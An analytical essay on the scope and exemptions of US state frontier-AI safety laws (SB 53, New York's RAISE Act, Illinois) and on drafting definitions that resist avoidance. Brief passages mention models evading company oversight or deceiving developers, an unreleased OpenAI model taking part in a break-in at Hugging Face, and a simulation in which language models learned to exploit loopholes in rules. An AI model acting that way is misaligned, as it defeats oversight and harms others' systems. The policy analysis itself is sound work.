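Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires that the auditor be able to read the unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states and everywhere else.

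### Companies inside and outside

McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law-firm note on the Illinois Act, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies the Act is likely to affect. Wiener gave Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that should bear heavier duties than startups. A complete list of affected companies is hard to compile because many developers do not publish their training compute. In mid-2025, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of such models currently exist and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

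Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that SB 53 regulates companies by size when small ones can also build risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company outside the law, but it illustrates the revenue test poorly because it trained its V3 model with only about a thirtieth of the compute in the state threshold. V3 would be outside the law however much DeepSeek earned.

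The revenue test matters more for a laboratory funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product on sale. At the cost Heim and Koessler estimate, that would pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations. If a company in that position trained a model above that threshold, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Lawmakers wanted to spare companies that lack Google's resources, but revenue doesn't measure how much a company has to spend.

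New York's original test came closer to measuring resources. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on all of them, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Under that test, a laboratory with no revenue could be a large developer. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced it with California's revenue test. Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint is a reason for clearer drafting, but it does not explain why the state should measure income instead of spending. A single definition does help companies that have to comply with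 both states' laws.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the amendments narrowed the group of large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The December text had closed a gap in the compute threshold by covering models distilled from covered ones, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced it, has no such clause. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

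The revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would owe only the lighter duties until January 2028, by which time it might have released several models.

SB 53's definitions do not explain how to count "gross revenues" either. Suppose customers pay $700 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 30 per cent. The developer could report $700 million and count as large, or report only its $490 million share and not count as large. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules, which may let it settle the question in that state.

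A company cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary, because the parent's revenue counts too. But the affiliate clause depends on control. A large company that pays for a laboratory's computers and owns a minority stake is usually not an affiliate, so its revenue is not added to the laboratory's.

New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium for researchers, though few universities could afford to reach the threshold anyway.

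### How SB 53 became narrower

The 2025 bill originally defined a large developer only by the 10^26 compute threshold, with no revenue test. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The committee's second analysis, written for a hearing that month, lists this change among many made "to address opposition concerns".

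The amendments also exempted models below the compute threshold. In the July version, the threshold of 10^26 operations helped determine which companies the bill covered, but a covered company's duties applied to all its general-purpose models. The final law applies the threshold to each model as well. A large developer can therefore release a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, or a small one distilled from its best model, without publishing a report on it.

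The July version would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definition of "large developer" by regulation from 2027, taking into account whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it and whether outsiders could check. The Attorney General could not have added poorly funded developers without the legislature's permission. The final law removed this power and instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. Any change requires a new statute. This gives companies more certainty and leaves elected members to decide who bears the duties, but every adjustment must go through the same lobbying that narrowed the original bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats which companies to cover as one of the main open questions in carrying out the law.

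Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, attributed the final changes to negotiations with the governor's office and others "to address good faith concerns about large developers". Wiener defended the amendments as fair because startups lack the resources of the largest companies, and he did not want to place "the same obligations" on them. He added that training above 10^26 operations is so expensive that only a limited number of laboratories can do it.

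Some changes made the law stricter. The July version with the $100 million test would have placed no duties on companies below that threshold, but the final law requires them to produce the short report and to report incidents. It also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

Diane Dixon, a Republican member of the committee, asked about dangerous developers with less than $500 million in revenue, who would be "under the radar". Wiener conceded that someone can always decide to ignore the law. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, pointed to the protection for employees who report dangers. That protection helps if a smaller company has someone in a safety role who is willing to speak.

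The business groups had support from the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 was meant to carry out that group's recommendations, but the group's report called thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable". It warned that they could miss small companies with risky models and catch large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also requiring a company to meet the compute test, but it can still miss small companies with risky models. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

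Anthropic supported the bill and its exemption for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models. It also had a commercial interest in the bill, because it already published a safety framework and risk reports, and the law would impose the same costs on its competitors.

### Models kept inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Developers commonly use a new model this way for weeks or months while they test it. For example, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues.

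All three state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In Illinois, the exception also covers researching the model. The public report on a new model is due at deployment, so a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one. A limited release to selected customers counts as deployment because they are third parties who use the model.

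Large developers still have duties for models they don't release. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and must explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish the assessments, but Wiener's amendments made the summaries confidential. The business groups still worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. Confidentiality partly addresses that concern, but outsiders cannot check what a company chose to assess.

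Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide the framework or the summaries. A laboratory that keeps its only model in-house earns nothing from selling it, so not releasing the model also helps the laboratory stay under the revenue threshold.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines American and European rules from 2025 and identifies three gaps. Some rules leave unclear whether they cover internal systems. Others check compliance at a single point in time, although a developer may keep changing a model it uses every day. Regulators also know much less than developers about what is running inside a company.

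SB 53 requires regular summaries, which suit a changing model better than a single report at release. The law also requires a developer's framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively" in-house, but does not define "extensively". California's emergency office also depends on what the company tells it. From 2028, auditors in Illinois should reduce this reliance on companies' own accounts, though their published reports may contain redactions.

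An unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at Hugging Face ten months after the legislature passed SB 53. The law covers incidents with unreleased models above its compute threshold, but a break-in at another company that injures no one probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model parameters that leads to injury, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer. The July 2025 version of the bill also included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered the cost to Hugging Face. The legislature seems to have excluded this kind of incident when it narrowed the definition.

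Andrš reads the EU's AI Act more broadly, arguing that a company need not sell a model to be bound by it. The Act's introductory text partly supports this. It exempts a provider from the duties for its own model when the provider uses the model for "purely internal processes", but only if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory may not meet the first condition if its unreleased model writes code for its products or generates training data for its next model.

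The argument has two difficulties. First, the Act's introductory text helps courts interpret it but creates no duties, and a model that isn't exempt is covered only if it also falls within the Act's scope. Second, even if a company's own use can count as putting a system into service, only use in the EU would qualify, and much of the internal use at issue takes place in the United States. Kwon and Casper add that for companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, the code is decisive, because it sets out how and when their duties begin. These companies may therefore have accepted more duties than the Act alone would require.

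LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not said that it relied on a narrow reading of the duty. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI recommends reading the reporting duty according to its purpose.

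### Models anyone can download

The state laws have no exemption for open-weight models. They define deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits published model weights well. A developer above both thresholds therefore owes the same reports whether it sells access to a model or gives the model away.

Some duties are easier to meet for an open model than they look. A developer cannot watch what strangers do with a model on their own computers, but under SB 53 the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. The law mostly does not cover people who modify the model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so a startup that fine-tunes a very large open model with a little computing of its own does not qualify.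 The business groups had asked for a clearer statement that the original developer is not responsible for versions that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final definitions do not include one.

Federal policy is more favorable to open models. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models came from Executive Order 14409, which let the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring. The order called for a classified testing process and a disclosure framework by 1 August 2026, but Forkast (2026) reported that nothing had appeared by then. The framework that followed in August reportedly exempts American open models.

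The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had favoured open models because startups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations can run them on data they may not send elsewhere, and American open models could become a standard abroad. The government can also download an open model and test it without the company's help. The argument against an exemption is that testing before release matters more for an open model, because a developer can withdraw or repair a model it hosts itself but cannot recall one that people have already copied.

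An exemption for American models also needs a rule for models that American companies build by fine-tuning Chinese ones. Otherwise, a company could claim the exemption for a model that originated abroad.

The federal exemption should not weaken the state laws much. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states can let developers follow a federal standard instead of some state duties if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while in Illinois it also covers frameworks and audits. A voluntary scheme that leaves out open models could hardly be equivalent for a developer of open models.

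### Has anyone moved?

The clearest documented way developers have gained exemptions is through changes to the laws. Companies and trade associations lobbied for narrower definitions and got some of them, so the laws now exclude products that earlier drafts would have covered.

No developer is known to have split itself up or held down its sales to stay below $500 million. The incentive is weak because the cost of a safety framework hardly depends on a developer's revenue, whereas crossing the threshold in the French labour law raised the cost of every worker. If the extra duties cost a company $5 million a year and it makes a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales, stopping at $500 million would make sense only if it otherwise expected sales below $525 million. A fast-growing laboratory would pass through that range in weeks. The minority stakes that cloud companies hold in AI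 laboratories keep revenue separate under the test, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and Amazon in Anthropic in 2023, before any of these laws.

Keeping models for internal use does not look like a response to the laws either. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when there was no frontier law to avoid. A developer also loses sales while it holds a model back. Researchers could check whether the time between the end of training and release changed after January 2026. They would need dates that developers seldom publish, and they would have to separate the law's effect from the effect of longer safety tests on more dangerous models.

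There is also no known case of a company publishing a model's parameters to qualify for the federal exemption, which would mean giving away its main asset to avoid a voluntary test. Withdrawing from a state is just as unattractive, because Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, and few developers could afford to exclude all three. But New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, so it would not apply to an unreleased model that a company trains and uses entirely in California.

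Users can also move into exemptions, and a British report may appear to show that they have. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other companies' models.

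The report shows demand for AI with weaker controls, but it does not connect that demand to any legal definition. The controls that attackers want to avoid, such as refusals, account checks and monitoring, are mostly the companies' own. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not prescribe which requests a model must refuse. The timing does not fit a legal explanation either, since California's duties began eight months before the rise and those of New York and Illinois had not yet begun.

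The use of resold access suggests that attackers are not moving to models outside the laws, since someone who buys a stolen or shared account may be using the models the laws cover and getting around the provider's terms of service instead. Attackers who choose an open model may do so because it is cheap and leaves no record with a provider, and those reasons would apply without any frontier law. To show that the definitions affected attackers' choices, the agency would need to know which models they used before and after a law took effect, and whether they had switched to ones below the law's thresholds. The agency's advice did not depend on the answer, since it judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

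## Ways to write a boundary that holds, and what each costs

Most of the laws described so far draw their boundaries with precise words or numbers, and people have found ways to stay just outside them. Drafters could instead use broader language, forbid avoidance in general terms, let a regulator change the boundary, or regulate something other than the technology. Each option would prevent some avoidance, but each has drawbacks, often for people who were not trying to avoid the law.

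### Precise rules and broad standards

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways of deciding when airline pilots must stop flying. A rule can ground every pilot at 60, as the American rule then did. It can ground anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it can use tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

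Diver asks whether readers agree on what a rule's words mean, how easily they can apply them, and how closely the results match the lawmaker's aim. The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave dangerous younger ones flying. The risk standard matches the aim closely, but two doctors may apply it differently. The tables could be objective and accurate, but they would be hard to use.

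Adding an exception to a clear rule brings back the problem of defining a boundary. If a law retires pilots at 60 but lets especially fit ones continue, it has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a five-mile run in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Colorado's hiring law had this problem when it exempted tools that only summarise information.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to work out their content in advance, while standards cost more for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards. A rule is therefore worth drafting when the same situation comes up often, as with job applications, while a standard suits rare events, such as a model breaking out of a test.

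A vague law gives careful companies a reason to keep well away from the boundary, but Weitzel (2025) argues in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that vague definitions may also attract developers who like risk and hope to game them. Very detailed definitions can be expensive to apply. To work out every product that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, a developer would have to read international conventions on ships' equipment, which a start-up can't afford to do.

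### General clauses against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who obey the words of a law but defeat its purpose. Many countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets officials cancel the tax saving from an arrangement even if it satisfies every specific rule. Britain's clause, passed in 2013, applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Congress wrote a similar test into US statute in 2010. Apart from its federal income tax savings, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose.

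A city could add such a clause to a law on hiring software, forbidding any redesign whose main purpose is to escape the audit. The hypothetical firm that replaced its ranking with five coloured bands would then have to show that the bands had some other use. The council would not have to predict every substitute for a ranking, such as bands, stars or traffic lights.

But motive alone is a poor test. A company that moved its face matching onto customers' phones only to stay outside the Illinois biometric law would fail it, even though the new design protects people from the loss that worried the legislature. A regulator applying the clause would therefore also have to decide whether the redesign defeats the law's purpose, and AI laws often have several purposes. Such a clause is easier to apply in tax law, because an official can calculate the tax that would have been due and demand it, whereas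 there is no equivalent sum for an audit that never took place.

The other drawback is uncertainty. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2005 that taxpayers get the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether they have abused the law. That protected people who had planned in good faith but weakened the clause, which Parliament tightened in 2024. Many tax authorities reduce the uncertainty by ruling on plans in advance. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough staff who understood the products.

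Courts sometimes reach a similar result without any clause, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it treated SCHUFA's credit scores as decisions.

### Naming the risk instead of AI

Schuett would leave the term "AI" out of the part of a law that sets its scope. Weitzel's survey of 100 definitions, from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, gives this some support. About a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a pocket calculator, and another third had no definition. Weitzel argues that even the EU AI Act's definition covers Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft. The Act's exclusion of simple software probably narrows the definition more than he allows, though the Act doesn't specify by how much.

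Schuett suggests that a law name the techniques, uses or abilities that create the risk, and combine them. His example is a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (supervised learning trains software on labelled examples). Such a law does not have to define intelligence, and it does not cover game-playing programs.

However, Schuett himself judges each of the three kinds of element under-inclusive when used alone. Combining them makes this worse, because a system has to meet every condition. A supplier that trained its face recognition on unlabelled pictures would fall outside his example, though its system would carry the same risk of a wrongful arrest. Techniques also go out of date. Weitzel notes that if a law on abusive images had been written around the main image-making method of 2018, it would have missed the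 method that had replaced it by 2024.

### One ban written four ways

A city that wants to stop its police from using face recognition could write the ban around the technology, the actor, the purpose or the result. These are invented wordings:

- Technology: "No city employee may use face recognition software."
- Actor: "Police officers may not run a face recognition search or ask anyone else to run one."
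- Purpose: "No city employee may use software to identify or follow a person in images for a criminal investigation."
- Result: "No city employee may request, receive or act on a person's identity or location if software worked it out from images, whoever ran the software and whatever it cost."

For the technology version, the council adopts the definition that Schuett recommends, which European privacy regulators wrote in 2012. It covers "the automatic processing of digital images which contain the faces of individuals" to identify them, verify who they are or sort them into categories.

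The familiar ways for an officer to get around such bans are emailing a photograph to a neighbouring force, receiving alerts from a private camera network, following a suspect's clothing on video, and opening a free trial account.

| Route or use | Technology | Actor | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring force | Arguably open | Closed for requests | Arguably open | Closed |
| Private network | Arguably open | Open for unrequested alerts | Arguably open | Closed |
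| Tracking by clothing | Unclear | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Free trial | Closed | Closed | Closed for investigations | Closed |
| Harmless uses caught | Unlocking a phone by face, sorting old photographs in the city archive | Finding a lost child | Searching forty hours of video for one red coat | Using a tip from a shop, or a match that clears a suspect |

The technology version covers free trials because its wording is "use" and not "buy". It covers searches through a neighbouring force or a private network only if sending a photograph to someone else counts as use, which the New Orleans police denied. It also covers some clothing searches, because the definition requires only that the images contain faces and that the software sorts people into categories. Read literally, it covers software that picks out men in red coats while their faces are in view, but not when they turn their backs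 to the camera.

The actor version deals with requests directly but lets officers receive alerts they haven't asked for. It also creates a new way around the rule. The city's transport department isn't the police, so it could run searches on its own initiative and pass on the names.

The purpose version applies whatever method is used. Staff can unlock their phones and look for lost children, and the police cannot avoid the rule by searching for coats instead of faces. But the officer who runs a search usually also states its purpose, and a search for a missing teenager may end up identifying a suspect. The wording also forbids searches of recorded video that save hours of work and identify nobody.

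Only the result version closes all four routes, because it applies regardless of who ran the software, what the software measured or what it cost. It also prohibits the most. Detectives could not act on a name from a shopkeeper's own camera system, even in a murder case, or on a match showing that their suspect was in another city. They would often not know whether they were breaking the rule, since an informant need not explain where a name came from.

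An exception for every result that nobody requested would reopen the private network, so a narrower one would work better. The council could allow a single unrequested result about a past crime, provided officers log it and tell the defence, and allow any result that helps a suspect. Standing alerts would stay forbidden. A friend in the next town could still learn to send matches without being asked, but the log would show the same sender's name repeatedly.

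If a council mainly wants a ban that police cannot get around, this amended result version is the best of the four. It still depends on records, and a search from a personal phone may leave the city without any.

The council could also test the wordings before voting. Diver suggests asking a sample of a rule's readers to decide hypothetical cases. Their agreement with the drafter's intended answers measures how well the rule fits its aim, their agreement with each other measures its clarity, and the time they take measures how easy it is to use. He warns that these measures are expensive and imperfect, but testing thirty officers on the four routes above would take only an afternoon.

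### Definitions that a regulator can update

A law's wording can also fail because the technology changes. Two LawAI researchers, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commented on the expert report that preceded SB 53. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect a law that isn't updated to end up covering the wrong systems by default.

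They discuss three fears about giving the job to an agency, with a remedy for each. Companies may face sudden changes, which can be addressed by reviews on a fixed timetable, with notice and a chance to comment. The agency may extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, so they propose a purpose clause that limits future updates, for example "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some field. The agency may also lack the knowledge to do the work, in which case it needs money, data and outside experts.

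An agency may also do too little, a risk Arnold and Bernardo discuss less. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions after pressure from businesses and the governor. France and Germany have pushed the European Commission to raise its compute threshold. When an agency can change the boundary, companies can lobby it between elections, and few voters follow the subject.

American law also limits how agencies can define terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) illustrates this with a case about electric motors. Congress had defined a "small electric motor" loosely, and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the department's definition because judges then had to accept an agency's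 reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so the department would have a harder time defending its definition today. Congress can still protect an agency's definition by expressly authorising the agency to write and revise it.

An agency's power to update a threshold has to include the power to replace the measure it is based on. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million operations a second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers kept passing the threshold, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Then the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to Bullock and colleagues. SB 1047 had a similar weakness, since it would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds from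 2027 but not replace compute with another measure.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The final version of SB 53 dropped the Attorney General's power to rewrite a key definition. The think tank wants Congress to have a federal standards body develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which could be updated as models change. It would track risk more closely than compute does, but it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in their own models.

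### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises that objection to capability tests and proposes covering companies instead of models. Its sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties for everything risky it does, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models.

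Some argue that laws should cover companies instead of models, because models change too fast to be a good target for regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover, yet it outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. It is also hard to say when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on all its models, so its reporting duties would not depend on how it counted them.

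They add that rules about uses can be much broader than their drafters intend. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs. It defined decisions so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's software chooses who sees the advertisement.

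A spending test could cover well-funded laboratories that SB 53's revenue test misses, and counting planned spending would avoid the revenue test's delay. A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. An independent laboratory that spends $900 million would still not be covered.

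Their proposal doesn't entirely avoid the problem of defining AI. It counts only research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a kind of comparison that Schuett criticises as vague. Arnold and Bernardo had already taken the opposite position on thresholds, preferring compute for now because it is measurable and hard to manipulate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to many smaller developers. They think covering the largest companies would still be necessary in that case, but concede that it might not be enough, and say they have no very good answer for the smaller developers. Among other measures, they favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

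### Laws that do not define AI

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition of "robot" exists. They warn that a California law on social media bots is so broad that it might treat a person with a smartphone as a bot, and that federal car safety standards assumed every driver was human. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", which means forbidding conduct such as dangerous driving whether a person or a machine is driving. Where a law must single out robots, they would have courts decide case by case what counts as one. If the law must have a definition, they would have a regulator write one that is easy to replace.

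The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes a stronger case for existing law in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that a separate regime for AI would free companies from rules on negligence, defective products, consumer protection and collusion, and that companies would find one new regulator easier to control than many state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout would strengthen existing laws and add new safety laws.

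A company cannot avoid a general duty of care by replacing a score with a band. But plaintiffs have to know what harmed them, and rejected job applicants seldom know. Liability also works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Teachout answers that investors will not fund products with such risks. Yet the companies she criticises have publicly warned of catastrophe and still raised money.

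General laws have boundaries too, as the actor lists in HIPAA and the 1986 communications law show.

### Whether a repair closes the route or moves it

There is no good before-and-after study of a repaired definition in an AI law. The closest experiment is a simulation. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 artificial rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed. They asked a language model for plans that would do well under each set of rules, had a second model score the results, and trained the first model on those scores. They never told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, their system added a ban on it to the rules and continued. A plan that broke a ban received no reward.

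In the real regulations, the trained model's plans matched 61 per cent of the gaps that lawmakers later closed, while methods that searched without training matched between 43 and 54 per cent. After each new ban, the search moved to subtler loopholes. Bans written by language models often stopped only the obvious version of a plan and left its mechanism intact.

The simulation left out much of what restrains real companies, including the cost of a redesign and judges who can decide that a clever plan defeats the law's purpose. The model's original training data may also have described some of the real loopholes. The result is therefore good evidence about narrow bans that lawmakers add one at a time, but weak evidence about broad standards. Adding an anti-avoidance clause to the same simulation would be a useful next test.

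American export controls on AI chips show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. The rule of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on one of its restricted chips and sold it in China as the A800. A year later regulators dropped the link-speed test and added one based on performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule, and in April 2025 the government required a licence to export that chip too.

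Each revision of the rule stopped one product, and the next product fitted the new wording. But the H20 had only about 15 per cent of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, by the measure used in the rule. A revision that leaves developers and users with a new workaround can still make that workaround less useful than the old one, which may be enough for a law that aims to slow them down.

### Leaving some gaps open on purpose

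Closing every route out of a law would mean covering small firms, university researchers and people who publish software for free. Weitzel suggests that lawmakers decide in advance whether they would rather cover too much or too little. A law on autonomous weapons should err toward covering too much, because a missed system could kill people. A law on telemarketing can err toward covering too little, because a few unwanted calls matter less than imposing costs on every app developer.

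Under the invented hiring law, a city might gain little by covering small firms. The audit cost €200,000, while redesigning the product to avoid it cost €40,000 plus 18 per cent of the firm's profit in the city. A firm that made a profit of €150,000 there would lose €67,000 by redesigning, so it would do that instead of paying for the audit. Without an anti-avoidance clause, ending an exemption for such firms would produce no additional audits.

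An exemption can be partial or temporary. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for smaller companies, and releasing a model from the rules after months of use in which it has not contributed to a particular risk. They would normally exempt open-source systems, but a regulator could include some of these systems with evidence that they add materially to a specific danger, that milder measures would not be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. Waiting for that evidence is riskier with open-weight models than with most products, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.
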